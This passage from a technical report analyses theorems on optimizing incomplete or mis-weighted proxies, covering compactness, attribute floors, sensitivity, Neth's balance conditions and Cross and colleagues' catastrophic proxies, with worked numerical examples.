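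4. The highest feasible value of the proxy is therefore above every value it takes in H. As the optimizer brings the proxy towards that highest value, the proxy passes its value at s\*, and any feasible state beyond that point lies outside H. Such a state still satisfies the budget and the other floors, so it can be outside H only because its utility is below u.

The proof also gives a value for B, namely the value of k at s\*. This depends on the proxy and on the other floors, but a more cautious threshold does not. Take the lowest value that k has anywhere in G(u). If the floor of k is below that, it is also below the value of k at s\*, whichever proxy the designer chose and wherever the other floors are. (This threshold is the report's own addition.)

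In the four-attribute recommender with exponential costs and a total budget of 128, for example, the cautious threshold for community well-being at u = 0 is about −16.25. If well-being can fall below that, optimizing any proxy that omits it drives true utility below zero. For the proxy made of revenue and engagement quality, with the floor of diversity at zero, the exact threshold is higher, at about −11.98.

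None of the four steps uses the assumption that true utility increases in every attribute. They need compactness, a continuous and strictly increasing budget constraint, a continuous proxy that increases in the attributes it measures, and a low enough floor. So this half of the theorem also covers attributes a person can have too much of, without rescaling, as long as more of the attribute always uses more of the budget.

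Suppose y is a room's temperature minus a comfortable 20 degrees, heating uses the budget, and true utility is x − y². With the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, x can't exceed 4.32, so y² can't exceed 4.32 − u in any state with utility of at least u. G(u) is therefore bounded. An optimizer that maximizes x turns the heating down as far as it can. True utility ends at about −20.7 if the temperature can fall 5 degrees below comfortable, and at about −396 if it can fall 20 degrees below.

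### Floors and thresholds in the two-attribute example

Neth's example uses the same budget, with true utility x + y and proxy x. Lowering the floor of y from 0 to −100 reduces the final true utility from about 4.25 to −95.68, while x increases by less than 0.08. Someone who watched only the proxy could hardly tell whether the result of optimization was mildly disappointing or disastrous.

The theorem works in the opposite direction, from a utility level to a floor. To find the threshold for u = 0, we take the state with the highest x among those that satisfy the budget and have utility of at least zero. In that state, x is about 4.318 and y is about −4.318. The optimizer can raise x further by lowering y by one more unit. This frees only 0.025 units of budget and adds only 0.002 to x, but it lowers true utility from 0 to about −1. The table gives the thresholds for several utility levels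 (calculated for this report).

| Utility level u | Optimization ends below u if the floor of y is below |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.26 |
| 0 | −4.32 |
| −10 | −14.32 |
| −100 | −104.32 |

The first row applies to a person who starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a utility of 6. That person ends up worse off if y can fall below 2, even though 2 is a respectable amount of beauty in this example. For u = 0 and below, the threshold is approximately u − 4.32, because x can contribute at most 4.32 and y must supply the rest. Utility cannot exceed 6.64, so for u = 7, G(u) is empty and optimization ends below that level wherever the floor is.

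### The converse, and where its proof overlooks the floors

The other half of the theorem covers the case where G(u) is not compact for some u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that there is then some proxy, and some path that maximizes it, along which utility keeps returning to at least a certain level. G(u) is closed because U and C are continuous, so if it is not compact, it must be unbounded. It therefore contains a sequence of states along which some attribute goes to plus or minus infinity.

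If the attribute rises without limit, it serves as the proxy. The path visits the states of the sequence in order. Between each state and the next, it passes through the state that has, for each attribute, the lower of their two values. Every point along the way has no more of any attribute than one of those two states, so the path stays within the budget. The proxy grows without limit, and utility is at least u at each state in the sequence, though it may dip in between.

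If the attribute falls without limit, the proof builds a proxy from all the other attributes. For each value of the falling attribute, it picks the best state and assigns it a proxy value that rises as the attribute falls. It then extends the proxy to all other states using the Tietze extension theorem, which states that a continuous function on a closed set can be extended continuously to the whole space.

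This argument is incomplete because the main theorem covers only strictly increasing proxies, and the Tietze theorem guarantees a continuous extension but not a strictly increasing one. Getting an increasing function with a prescribed behavior requires constructing it, as Cross and colleagues do to prove a result about proxies that include every attribute.

The more serious gap is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell check that the path stays within the budget, but not that it never falls below the floors. In Neth's example of failed compactness (budget x + y ≤ 5, true utility x + 2y), the sequence could run from x = −6 and y = 5 to x = −16 and y = 10 and so on, always with a utility of 4. If x has a floor at −10, the second state is impossible. The conclusion still holds here, because an optimizer that maximizes y ends at x = −10 and y = 15, with a true utility of 20.

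With three attributes, the conclusion can fail. (The example and the repair that follows are the report's own.) Suppose that the proxy is m, that it omits p and q, and that true utility is m + p + q. The budget is

m ≤ 20 + 3d − 2ᵖ − 2^q,

where d is the distance below zero of whichever of p and q is higher, and d is zero unless both are negative. Cutting p or q alone therefore frees very little, but cutting both together frees a lot. The table shows where maximizing m leads.

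| Floor of p | Floor of q | Final m | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| −100 | 0 | 19 | −81 |
| 0 | −100 | 19 | −81 |
| −100 | −100 | 320 | 120 |

For every proxy and every attribute it omits, utility falls without limit as that attribute's floor drops and the other floors stay fixed. But compactness fails, because p and q can fall together forever while utility rises. So the theorem's two claims are not equivalent if B may depend on the other floors, which the forward half of the published proof holds fixed.

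They become equivalent if we require a B that works wherever the other floors are. The cautious threshold from the forward half already meets this requirement. For the converse, suppose first that G(u) contains states in which some attribute k is as low as we like. We can pick one of these states and set each attribute's floor to its value there. Every feasible state then has at least as much of every attribute, so its utility is at least u. Since we can do this with k as low as we like, no B makes optimization costly at any level below u.

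The remaining possibility is that no attribute falls without limit in G(u). Some attribute must then rise without limit while the others stay above certain values. An optimizer that maximizes that attribute can raise it forever without lowering any other, so again there is no unlimited loss. This version of the proof doesn't need the Tietze theorem, but it does assume that true utility increases in every attribute.

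Even when repaired, the converse has limited use for judging a particular case. If compactness fails, then for some proxy and some set of floors true utility does not fall without limit, but these need not be the proxy and floors in that case. In the three-attribute example, the compactness condition fails, yet a person in a world where only p can fall to −100 still ends at a utility of −81.

### Any omitted attribute, or some omitted attribute

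The published theorem covers every omitted attribute k. Neth restates it with "some unmentioned feature k", which is a weaker claim. Suppose a department's proxy omits both the significance and the originality of its papers. Under the published theorem, a low enough floor for either one guarantees the loss. Neth's version implies this only for at least one of them, without identifying which. The proof supports the published version because it works for any omitted attribute.

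As if-and-only-if statements, the "some" and "any" wordings are equivalent once B has to work for all positions of the other floors. This is because the theorem covers all subset proxies, including those that omit a single attribute, for which "some" and "any" mean the same. The difference matters when one applies the forward half to a proxy that omits several attributes. An analyst then needs only one suitable omitted attribute, and should look for the one that can fall furthest below its threshold.

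Summaries tend to leave out the floor condition. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplementary material to the version that the NeurIPS reviewers saw, has the same theorem and proofs as the published paper, but its explanation after the theorem presents compactness as the key criterion and omits the low floor. The published explanation adds the floor as a second criterion.

Cross and colleagues summarize the theorem as giving conditions under which omitting one attribute always results in catastrophe. Under their strict definition, a proxy is catastrophic if optimizing it takes true utility to its lowest feasible level. The theorem doesn't imply that utility falls that far. In Neth's example with floors at zero, maximizing x ends at a utility of 4.25, while the worst feasible state has a utility of 0. They also define a proxy as η-catastrophic if optimizing it takes expected utility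 to η or below, which is closer to u-costly.

### Sensitivity

Checking compactness directly means examining a whole family of sets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a shortcut based on the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which they define as the slope of U with respect to that attribute divided by the slope of C. It measures how much utility rises when the optimizer uses the next unit of budget on that attribute. Sensitivity falls as the attribute rises if each further unit adds less utility, uses more of the budget, or both.

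In Neth's example, U has a slope of 1 in each attribute, and each further unit of an attribute takes more budget than the last. The sensitivity of x is therefore 1/(0.69 × 2ˣ), and that of y has the same form. At the best state, where both attributes are 3.32, both sensitivities are about 0.14, so moving a little budget from one to the other gains nothing. When the optimizer has pushed y down to 0, a small amount of budget adds 1.44 utility per unit if spent on y and 0.08 if spent on x. At y = −10, the figure for y is about 1,480. The optimizer still keeps taking budget from y because the proxy doesn't depend on y.

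Proposition 1 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper gives conditions that together guarantee compactness:

- U and C are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of functions of one attribute (plus a constant).
- The sensitivity of every attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and it tends to zero.
- The slope of C with respect to every attribute is always at least some fixed positive number η.

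Separability is a strong assumption because it excludes cases in which the value of one attribute depends on how much there is of another, as when originality adds more value to a significant paper than to an insignificant one. Theorem 2 itself does not need this assumption.

### A proof of Proposition 1

The published proof shows that every straight line from a feasible state eventually leaves the budget or drops below utility u. This alone doesn't prove that G(u) is bounded, because there may be no single limit on how far the lines go before leaving the set. For example, the strip between y = x² and y = x² + 1 extends forever, yet every straight line eventually leaves it.

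A change of units fills the gap and makes the result easier to see. (The following proof is the report's own.) Instead of measuring an attribute in its natural units, measure it by its budget cost, zᵢ. Because the slope of C is at least η everywhere, the cost covers the whole number line and determines the attribute uniquely. If R is the total budget, the constraint becomes

z₁ + z₂ + … + z_L ≤ R,

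which is linear. Utility is still a sum with one term for each attribute, and the slope of each term with respect to zᵢ is exactly the attribute's sensitivity. The slope never increases, so each term is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards or runs straight, and it flattens out as spending grows.

Let σ be the smallest of the sensitivities at zero cost. Because every sensitivity tends to zero as cost rises, all of them are below σ/2 beyond some cost. Raising costs above zero therefore adds at most σ/2 of utility per unit, plus a fixed amount for the early units, where sensitivity can be higher. Cutting an attribute's cost below zero loses at least σ of utility per unit, because sensitivity is no lower there than at zero.

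Let P be the total of all positive costs and N the total by which the other costs lie below zero. The budget requires P ≤ R + N. If A collects the fixed amounts, utility is at most

A + (σ/2)(R + N) − σN = A + σR/2 − σN/2.

Each unit that the optimizer moves from one attribute to others thus lowers utility by at least σ/2 in the long run. For utility to be at least u, N can't exceed R + 2(A − u)/σ, and P can't exceed that bound plus R. Every cost is then bounded, so G(u) is bounded in cost units. G(u) is also closed, so it is compact, and it stays compact when we convert the costs back into the original units because the conversion is continuous.

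This change of units can also complete the published proof. In cost units G(u) is convex, and every unbounded closed convex set contains a half-line, so checking every straight line is enough.

*Avoiding the Midas Touch* states Proposition 1 in terms of the feasible states instead of the budget alone. If feasible states must also respect the floors, the set of feasible states is bounded whatever the sensitivities are, because the floors limit all attributes from below and a budget with a slope of at least η limits them from above. The published version of the proposition correctly leaves the floors out.

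### Testing the conditions

A case with strongly diminishing returns passes the test. Let the budget be x + y ≤ 10 and true utility be −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. Each unit of either attribute uses 1 unit of the budget and does less good than the one before. C and the utility function are both separable, the slope of C is always 1, and the sensitivities are e⁻ˣ and e⁻ʸ, which fall towards zero as x and y grow. The best state is x = y = 5, with a utility of about −0.01. The table, calculated for this report, shows what happens when the proxy is x.

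| Floor of y | Final value of x | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1.00 |
| −2 | 12 | −7.39 |
| −5 | 15 | −148.41 |
| −10 | 20 | −22,026 |

Here the proxy rises by one unit for every unit that y loses, so lower floors produce large gains in x as well as large losses in utility. In Neth's example the proxy barely changes. Both cases are compatible with compactness, so the size of the proxy's gain doesn't indicate the size of the loss in utility.

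Neth's example fails one condition of Proposition 1. The slope of C with respect to y is 0.69 × 2ʸ, which approaches zero as y falls, so no fixed η works as a minimum slope. Compactness still holds, as the proposition's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The minimum slope is meant to prevent an attribute from falling forever with little loss of utility. In Neth's example, pushing y from 0 towards minus infinity frees only 1 unit of budget in total, but true utility falls by a full unit for every unit that y falls.

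A weaker requirement can therefore replace the minimum slope: each attribute's cost grows without limit as the attribute rises, and its contribution to utility falls without limit as the attribute falls. The same proof works with minor changes, and this extension is also the report's own. Neth's example meets this requirement, but a utility with a lower bound does not. The condition on sensitivity still excludes a linear utility with a linear budget, where the rate of exchange between two attributes never changes.

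In a real case, it helps to ask how much the next unit of the omitted attribute is worth, per unit of budget, when very little of it is left. An employer, for example, might compare the harm that losing another hour of sleep does to an exhausted employee with the value of the extra hour of work. If the harm per hour keeps growing, or stays the same while the value of extra work shrinks, the case resembles those in which compactness holds.

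### Whether the theorem merely restates its assumptions

The NeurIPS reviewer who objected that the assumptions of strict increase in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper "are doing a lot of work" also restated each result in plain words. The reviewer restated Theorem 2 as the claim that moving arbitrarily far must lower utility arbitrarily far, unless one can move arbitrarily far without doing so. Proposition 1 was restated as the claim that one can lower utility arbitrarily far if the boundary and the slope of utility have a certain shape.

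The forward half of the theorem has a short proof once we know that an omitted attribute k ends at its floor. If the floor is lower than the value of k in every state of G(u), then the final state is not in G(u). This state satisfies the budget, so its utility must be below u.

One reviewer is right that the argument needs a budget that strictly increases in the omitted attribute and a proxy that increases in what it measures. But the loss doesn't depend on true utility increasing in every attribute, an assumption that another reviewer listed as unjustified.

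The charge that the theorem is nearly a tautology seems about half right. Compactness already implies that feasible states far enough away are bad. But the compactness condition involves neither a proxy nor an optimizer. The theorem adds that, if the floor is low enough, no subset proxy, however well chosen, and no route that maximizes it, however gentle, will keep the optimizer among the good states. The equivalence is not trivial either, because whether it holds depends on how one treats the other floors.

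The reviewer also suggested making utility linear and the budget convex, so that a picture could accompany each result, and raised the score to 7 when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell planned to do this. The meta-reviewer noted the complaint that the conditions and results were "not very transparent" and found the proposed changes reasonable. In the published paper, the recommender example has a linear utility and a convex budget, but the theorem and its proof remain general. Neth's example fits the reviewer's suggestion better than the recommender example, because its budget is strictly increasing everywhere and the loss grows without limit as the floor drops.

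## Checking whether the loss is unlimited, limited or absent

The main theorem guarantees an unlimited loss only if the compactness condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If either requirement fails, the analyst has to look at the floors, the shape of the utility function and the exchange rates between the attributes.

### Constant exchange rates

Compactness fails whenever true utility and the budget are both linear and there are two or more attributes. In Neth's linear example, true utility is x + 2y and the budget is x + y ≤ 5. The proxy is y, and maximizing it does no harm. The table (calculated for this report) adds the other possible proxy, x, and shows where true utility ends up under each.

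| Floor of the omitted attribute | Proxy y, omitting x | Proxy x, omitting y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| −10 | 20 | −5 |
| −100 | 110 | −95 |

If y has a floor of b, an optimizer that maximizes x ends at x = 5 − b and y = b. True utility is then 5 + b, which falls without limit as the floor drops. Both columns describe the same person with the same budget, so knowing that the person wants more of everything and that the attributes compete for resources is not enough to tell whether the loss is unlimited, limited or absent. A proxy can also be unsafe when compactness fails.

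Maximizing x loses 1 unit of utility for every unit of budget it takes from y, and a lower floor lets the optimizer take more. If true utility were x + y, moving budget from y to x would not change it, and maximizing either proxy would give a true utility of 5 whatever the floors were. So with constant rates and one attribute on each side, the analyst can identify the type of loss without checking compactness. The loss grows without limit as the omitted attribute's floor drops if that attribute adds more utility per unit of budget than the included one, and there is no loss otherwise.

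### Whether the rates stay constant

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that extreme results can be correct when returns are constant. He imagines a robot that can stand on a left or a right square, with a neutral square between them. It gives a 50.1% probability to the hypothesis that turns on the left square count, and 49.9% to the same hypothesis about the right square. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, though this looks like a typical case of overoptimization. Someone who cares only about the right square would also choose this policy if they didn't know in advance which hypothesis would be slightly more probable, because walking back and forth wastes turns on the neutral square.

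The result changes if returns diminish even slightly. Armstrong makes each further turn on a square worth 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there, and has the robot discount the future. The best policy then keeps returning to both squares, whatever the two probabilities are, as long as neither is zero. He concludes that people fear extreme outcomes because they know that their values have diminishing returns. For example, twice as much friendship would not make up for a universe without fun.

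He also suggests a way to recognize such values, which is to imagine two small changes that together leave the world as good as before, then make each a million times larger. If the result is much worse, the rates are not constant. This test is useful for examining utility, but it leaves out the budget. In the happiness-and-beauty example, true utility is x + y, so a swap that leaves utility unchanged on a small scale also does so on a large one. Maximizing x still causes an unlimited loss as the floor of y drops, because under the budget each further unit of x requires giving up more y. Sensitivity accounts for both utility and the budget, so it is safer to check.

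Armstrong lists four conditions under which one need not unduly fear optimization:

- The optimizer weighs the candidate objectives by their probability, instead of maximizing only the likeliest one.
- The ideal objective is among the candidates, and the method of learning does not penalize it, for example for being complicated.
- All the candidates are on a comparable scale.
- Where values have diminishing returns, the candidates include this.

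A designer who supplies a subset proxy violates the second condition, because no candidate contains the omitted attribute. Armstrong's defense of extreme results therefore doesn't extend to the proxies in the 2020 theorem. He thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure.

He adds that errors do less damage if the boundary of what is achievable is rounded, because a small error moves the outcome only slightly along it, whereas on a flat boundary it can move the outcome from one end to the other. But omitting an attribute is a large error, so the optimizer in the happiness-and-beauty example goes to the corner even though the budget has a rounded edge.

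In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah pointed out that the robot cannot learn anything more about what the person wants. If it could, treating its current best guess as a fixed objective would almost always be worse. Armstrong agreed.

### High floors

If compactness holds, the size of the loss depends on the floor and the starting state. Neth considers compactness too weak in one respect, because a high floor can turn the loss into a gain. The table (calculated for this report) shows how maximizing x in the happiness-and-beauty example affects people who start at (2, 2) and at (3, 3), where their utilities are 4 and 6.

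| Floor of y | Final true utility | Change from (2, 2) | Change from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.29 | −0.71 | −2.71 |
| 0 | 4.25 | +0.25 | −1.75 |
| 1 | 5.17 | +1.17 | −0.83 |
| 2 | 6.00 | +2.00 | 0 |

The person at (2, 2) can gain because that state uses only 8 of the 20 units of budget. With floors at zero, the lowest utility among states that use the whole budget is 4.25, which occurs only at the two corners. So in this example, optimizing the proxy can help only somebody who starts with unused budget.

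A reader's comment on Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) makes the same point with constant rates. True utility is x + 2y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x. The world starts at x = 2 and y = 10, with a utility of 22 and 8 units of resources unused. Raising x to 10 uses them up and lifts utility to 30. After that, x can rise only if y falls by the same amount, and utility drops to 20 by the time x = 20 and y = 0.

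The commenter adds that if the resources had been fully used from the start, the damage would have begun immediately. To decide whether to begin optimizing, one has to know how much of the resources is idle and whether the missing attribute is worth more than the measured one, even when utility and the limit are known to be linear and exactly one attribute is known to be missing.

### Utility with a lower bound

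Neth also argues that compactness is too strong an assumption, because no utility function with a lower bound satisfies it. If true utility never falls below some number m, every state has utility of at least m, so G(m) contains every state that satisfies the budget. That set is unbounded, because having less of everything never violates the budget, so G(m) is not compact.

The argument also works for one attribute at a time (an extension made for this report). If a single attribute can be lowered forever from some state within the budget without utility falling below some level, then G(u) is unbounded for that level and compactness fails. The condition therefore requires utility to fall without limit as any one attribute is lowered. It fails for a recommender's designer whose losses from low ad revenue stop at bankruptcy, however much harm the community might suffer.

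Neth finds this implausible, since a proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. There are also independent reasons to prefer bounded utility functions, and he cites work by Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs on the problems unbounded ones cause in decisions under uncertainty. His example replaces x + y with its sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. The best state is still x = y = 3.32, and maximizing x still leads to the corner. The table (calculated for this report) shows the final utility on both scales.

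| Floor of y | Final x + y | Final sigmoid utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0.986 |
| −2 | 2.30 | 0.909 |
| −5 | −0.68 | 0.336 |
| −10 | −5.68 | 0.003 |

The best feasible state has a sigmoid utility of 0.999. The loss is therefore only about 1% of the scale with a floor at zero, but nearly all of it with a floor at −10. The loss can never exceed 1, but utility can get arbitrarily close to 0, the bottom of the scale.

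A slightly different form of the theorem avoids this criticism. The forward half of the proof uses compactness only at the one level u. For the sigmoid, G(u) is compact at every level above 0, so the proof works at each of them. Optimization brings utility below 0.01, for instance, if beauty can fall below about −8.9. We can therefore drop the utility numbers and require that, for every state t, the feasible states at least as good as t form a compact set. Then, for every t, a low enough floor makes optimization end in something worse than t. This restatement, which is the report's own, depends only on how the person ranks states, so it holds for both x + y and its sigmoid.

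The restated condition still correctly excludes cases where one attribute can do only limited harm compared with the others. For example, if true utility is x (happiness) plus 3 times the sigmoid of y (beauty), beauty contributes between 0 and 3. Utility at the starting point (3, 3) is 5.86. Maximizing x lowers it to 5.75 if the floor of y is 0 and to 4.32 if the floor is −10, and lower floors make practically no further difference. The loss is at most about 1.54 because losing all beauty is only as bad as losing a limited amount of happiness.

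All of Cross and colleagues' results concern value functions with an upper and a lower bound, so losses cannot be unlimited. A catastrophic proxy takes human value below a level η, which must lie within those bounds. They call the gap between the best possible value and η the maximum regret, but it is the least people can lose compared with the best outcome, because η is an upper limit on the value they end up with.

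### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. The first theorem shows that the omitted attributes end at their floors, and each condition builds on this by specifying a sense in which that outcome is bad.

*Minimal Balance* is the condition that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, some omitted attribute is above its floor. Optimizing the proxy ends with all omitted attributes at their floors, so it cannot end in a best state. The condition still holds after any change to the utility function that keeps the same set of best states, even if the change reorders all the others.

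Minimal Balance and compactness are independent. The sigmoid example satisfies Minimal Balance without compactness. Neth's example of compactness without Minimal Balance has the budget 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility x + 2y, floors at zero and y as the proxy. Here x uses so much of the budget and adds so little utility that the best state has none of it, and maximizing y leads to that same state. The floor matters here too, again by this report's calculation. If x could fall to −1, the best state would have x at −0.26 and a utility of 7.21, while maximizing y would end at x = −1 with a utility of 7, so Minimal Balance would hold.

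Neth gives a heuristic argument for the condition by comparing the attributes to parties bargaining over fixed resources. The proxy represents only some of the parties, and a good settlement would not leave all the others with nothing. The comparison seems circular. In John Nash's standard model, the solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, which is zero if any party gains nothing. A person whose utility is a weighted sum has no such reason to give every attribute a share, as the example with expensive x shows.

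A person can fall short of the best state and still gain, as the person who starts at (2, 2) does. Neth therefore adds a stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor at the start and that every feasible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. The final state has this attribute at its floor, so optimization must eventually leave the person worse off than before.

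Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because a best state is at least as good as the start and so can't have that attribute at its floor. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking of states, which can be incomplete. In the happiness-and-beauty example with floors at zero, it correctly holds for the person at (3, 3) and correctly fails for the person at (2, 2). In the usual picture of overoptimization, utility rises before it falls, but Actual Balance also allows utility to fall from the beginning.

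Compactness and a low floor together guarantee Actual Balance. The argument for this is the report's own. Let u be the utility of the starting state, and suppose that an omitted attribute's floor is below the lowest value the attribute takes in G(u). The starting state is in G(u), so the attribute starts above its floor. Any feasible state with the attribute at its floor is outside G(u), so its utility is below u. Without compactness, an analyst can look for other reasons to believe Actual Balance.

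### How much Actual Balance assumes

Actual Balance is too strict in one respect, because it can fail even when optimization lowers utility. It fails for the four-attribute recommender with the sum-of-squares budget and floors at zero, where maximizing revenue plus engagement quality lowered utility from 16 to 14.14. With well-being at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77 each, utility would be 17.32, which is higher than at the start. The same is true with diversity at zero instead. Actual Balance covers only cases where one omitted attribute is at zero, whereas the optimizer drives both to zero together.

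A weaker condition is enough, namely that every feasible state with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than the start. In the recommender, the best such state has a utility of 14.14, which is lower than at the start, so the condition holds. Neth's explanation of Actual Balance in words and his proof that it implies Minimal Balance use only this weaker condition.

The weaker form of the condition is very close to the conclusion that optimization does harm. Under the first theorem, the final state has every omitted attribute at its floor. The condition requires all such states to be worse than the start. The proxy here ranks these states in the same order as true utility, so the final state is the best of them, and the condition holds exactly when optimization does harm. The same equivalence holds for Actual Balance itself whenever there are only two attributes.

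The condition is still useful because it doesn't depend on the optimizer or the proxy's weights, so anyone who accepts it has an argument against every proxy built from the same measured attributes. To check it, the analyst only has to compare the present state with the best state the measured attributes could produce if every omitted attribute were at its minimum. A head of department can often make that comparison without being able to write down a utility function.

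*All I know is Goodhart* goes further and treats the bare conclusion as information the optimizer can use. Suppose an agent knows the proxy and considers every possible error in it as likely as the opposite error. The errors then cancel out, so the agent maximizes the proxy. If it also learns that maximizing the proxy would leave people worse off than some default policy, this rules out more errors on one side than on the other. The errors no longer cancel, and the agent will generally choose a different policy. One reader objected that the agent may find another policy with a high proxy score that the warning doesn't cover. That seems right unless the agent knows more about where the proxy goes wrong.

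### When Actual Balance is plausible

Neth defends Actual Balance with the idea that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. He cites Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before finding out why somebody put it up. For his department, he says that publishing any number of papers of minimal significance would be worse than the status quo.

How convincing this is depends on the kind of attribute. Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) divides the things people may care about into three kinds. Some are valuable roughly in proportion to their amount. Others are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds. The third kind become disastrous when negative, such as suffering, if it is measured so that less suffering gives a higher number.

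If a necessary attribute can fall below its critical level, Actual Balance is easy to defend. Suppose happiness counts only if beauty is at least 1, and utility is otherwise zero. A person who starts at (3, 3) has a utility of 3. Maximizing happiness with a floor of 0 for beauty reduces utility to 0, so the loss is total but limited. A larger budget would not help. Compactness fails in this example, and so do two other assumptions of the main theorem, since utility jumps at the critical level and does not always increase. The first theorem needs none of these assumptions, so the argument from Actual Balance still works.

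The case is weaker for attributes whose value is proportional to their amount, and it depends on the budget not changing. In the happiness-and-beauty example with floors at zero, the person at (3, 3) loses 1.75 with a budget of 20. With a budget of 65, maximizing x would end at x = 6 and the person would break even, and with a larger budget they would gain. An AI system that also increases the available resources can therefore make Actual Balance false, so an analyst who expects this should check the condition against the larger budget.

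The starting state can also be poor. If many resources are idle, using them only for the attributes in the objective may still be an improvement. An omitted attribute may also be near its minimum already, as diversity might be on a platform that has ranked posts by engagement for years. Further optimization can then lower it only slightly, although the platform may be far below what it could achieve.

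*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* points out that putting an attribute in the wrong class is a source of error. An objective that treats a necessary attribute as merely valuable may sacrifice it for more of something else. An analyst who makes the same mistake will underestimate the loss.

### Measuring the loss

Neth defines two measures of loss for cases where the proxy has a single best state. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of that state. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility of the proxy's best state, so it is never larger than the ideal loss. Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the actual loss positive.

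In the happiness-and-beauty example with floors at zero, the ideal loss is 2.40. The actual loss is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, starting from (2, 2). These figures help decide whether to pay for a better objective. Finding and maximizing true utility is better than maximizing the proxy if it costs less than the ideal loss. Leaving things alone is often a third option, and the table (calculated for this report) includes it.

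| Start | Leave things alone | Maximize the proxy | Maximize true utility at a cost of 1 | Maximize true utility at a cost of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 5.64 | 4.14 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 5.64 | 4.14 |

If the true objective costs 1, the person at (2, 2) should pay for it, while the person at (3, 3) should do nothing. If it costs 2.5, the person at (2, 2) does best with the proxy.

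Both measures require the cost to be in the same units as utility, and a utility scale on which differences are meaningful. The balance conditions don't require such a scale. On the sigmoid scale, the ideal loss in the same example is only 0.013, although the ranking of states is unchanged. If several states maximize the proxy, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true utility as a worst case.

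How true utility combines the attributes can matter as much as the scale. Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) describes an agent that can invest 1,000 units in 1,005 variables, all of which start at zero and cannot go lower. People care about five known variables and about 100 of the others, but the agent doesn't know which 100. Returns diminish, so investing 200 units in a variable raises it to only about 14. The table compares three ways of investing under two assumptions about true utility. The figures, calculated for this report, leave out a refinement in which some variables take 40 times as much investment to raise.

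| Investment | True utility if it is the mean of the 105 variables | True utility if it is the lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the five known variables | 0.67 | 0 |
| Equal amounts in all 1,005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal amounts in the right 105, if the agent knew them | 3.09 | 3.09 |

Investing only in the known variables amounts to maximizing a subset proxy. If true utility is the mean, this has an ideal loss of 2.41 but still improves on the starting point. If true utility is the lowest value, spending the whole budget does not raise it at all. Nobody ends up worse off in either case, because every variable started at its floor.

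The post recommends that the agent maximize the expected value of true utility, using what it knows about the variables it can't identify. If true utility is the lowest variable's value, and no variable takes more resources to increase than the others, the agent invests equally in all of them. The post notes that the agent first needs a list of the thousand candidates. A variable missing from that list would get no investment, just as under the proxy.

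## Checking proxies that omit nothing or only correlate with what matters

If the proxy increases in every attribute the person values, the first theorem no longer applies, because no attribute is omitted. But the proxy may still weigh the attributes wrongly, and Cross and colleagues work out how much harm that can do. In their setup, researchers can check only that an agent's value function resembles the human one in some specified way. If it does, the researchers deploy the agent, and it optimizes the world.

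### Optimizers and catastrophic proxies

The 2020 model follows a single path of states, whereas Cross and colleagues work with probabilities. Their optimizer takes an amount of optimizing power, a target value function and a starting probability distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. It must meet four conditions:

- With no power, the distribution stays the same.
- More power never lowers the expected value of the target.
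- As power grows without limit, the probability of ending close to the target's highest value approaches 1.
- As power grows without limit, the expected value of the target approaches that highest value.

For bounded value functions, the last two conditions are equivalent. One optimizer of this kind, the Boltzmann optimizer, gradually moves probability from worse states to better ones, while another jumps straight to a best state.

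A proxy is η-catastrophic if expected human value ends at η or below for every such optimizer and every starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability. The definition is strict because it covers every optimizer. If a proxy ranks a good state and a terrible one equally at the top, some optimizer will choose the good one, so the proxy doesn't count as catastrophic.

### Every attribute included, with the wrong weights

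A tradeoff proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in all the attributes. For example, true utility might be 2a + b and the proxy a + 2b. The main result about such proxies uses the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. By Theorem 6.1 of Cross and colleagues, if the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when true utility is η or lower somewhere on the frontier.

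Half of the proof shows that if utility is above η everywhere on the frontier, optimizing a tradeoff proxy cannot bring utility down to η. Away from the frontier, an optimizer could raise one attribute without lowering any other, which would raise the proxy, so every tradeoff proxy has its best states on the frontier.

For the other half, the chosen point can be anywhere on the frontier, however bad it is. With two attributes, the states that have at least as much of both form a quadrant with its corner at that point, and the quadrant touches the feasible set only there. A downward-sloping curve can therefore pass through the corner and otherwise stay outside the feasible set. Cross and colleagues construct a proxy that is constant along this curve, higher above it and lower below it. The proxy increases in both attributes, and the chosen point is the only feasible state that maximizes it.

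Their example is an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and it values both. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but please customers less. One end of the frontier is the state with the most meals and no satisfaction, so optimizing some proxy that increases in both quantities leads to that state.

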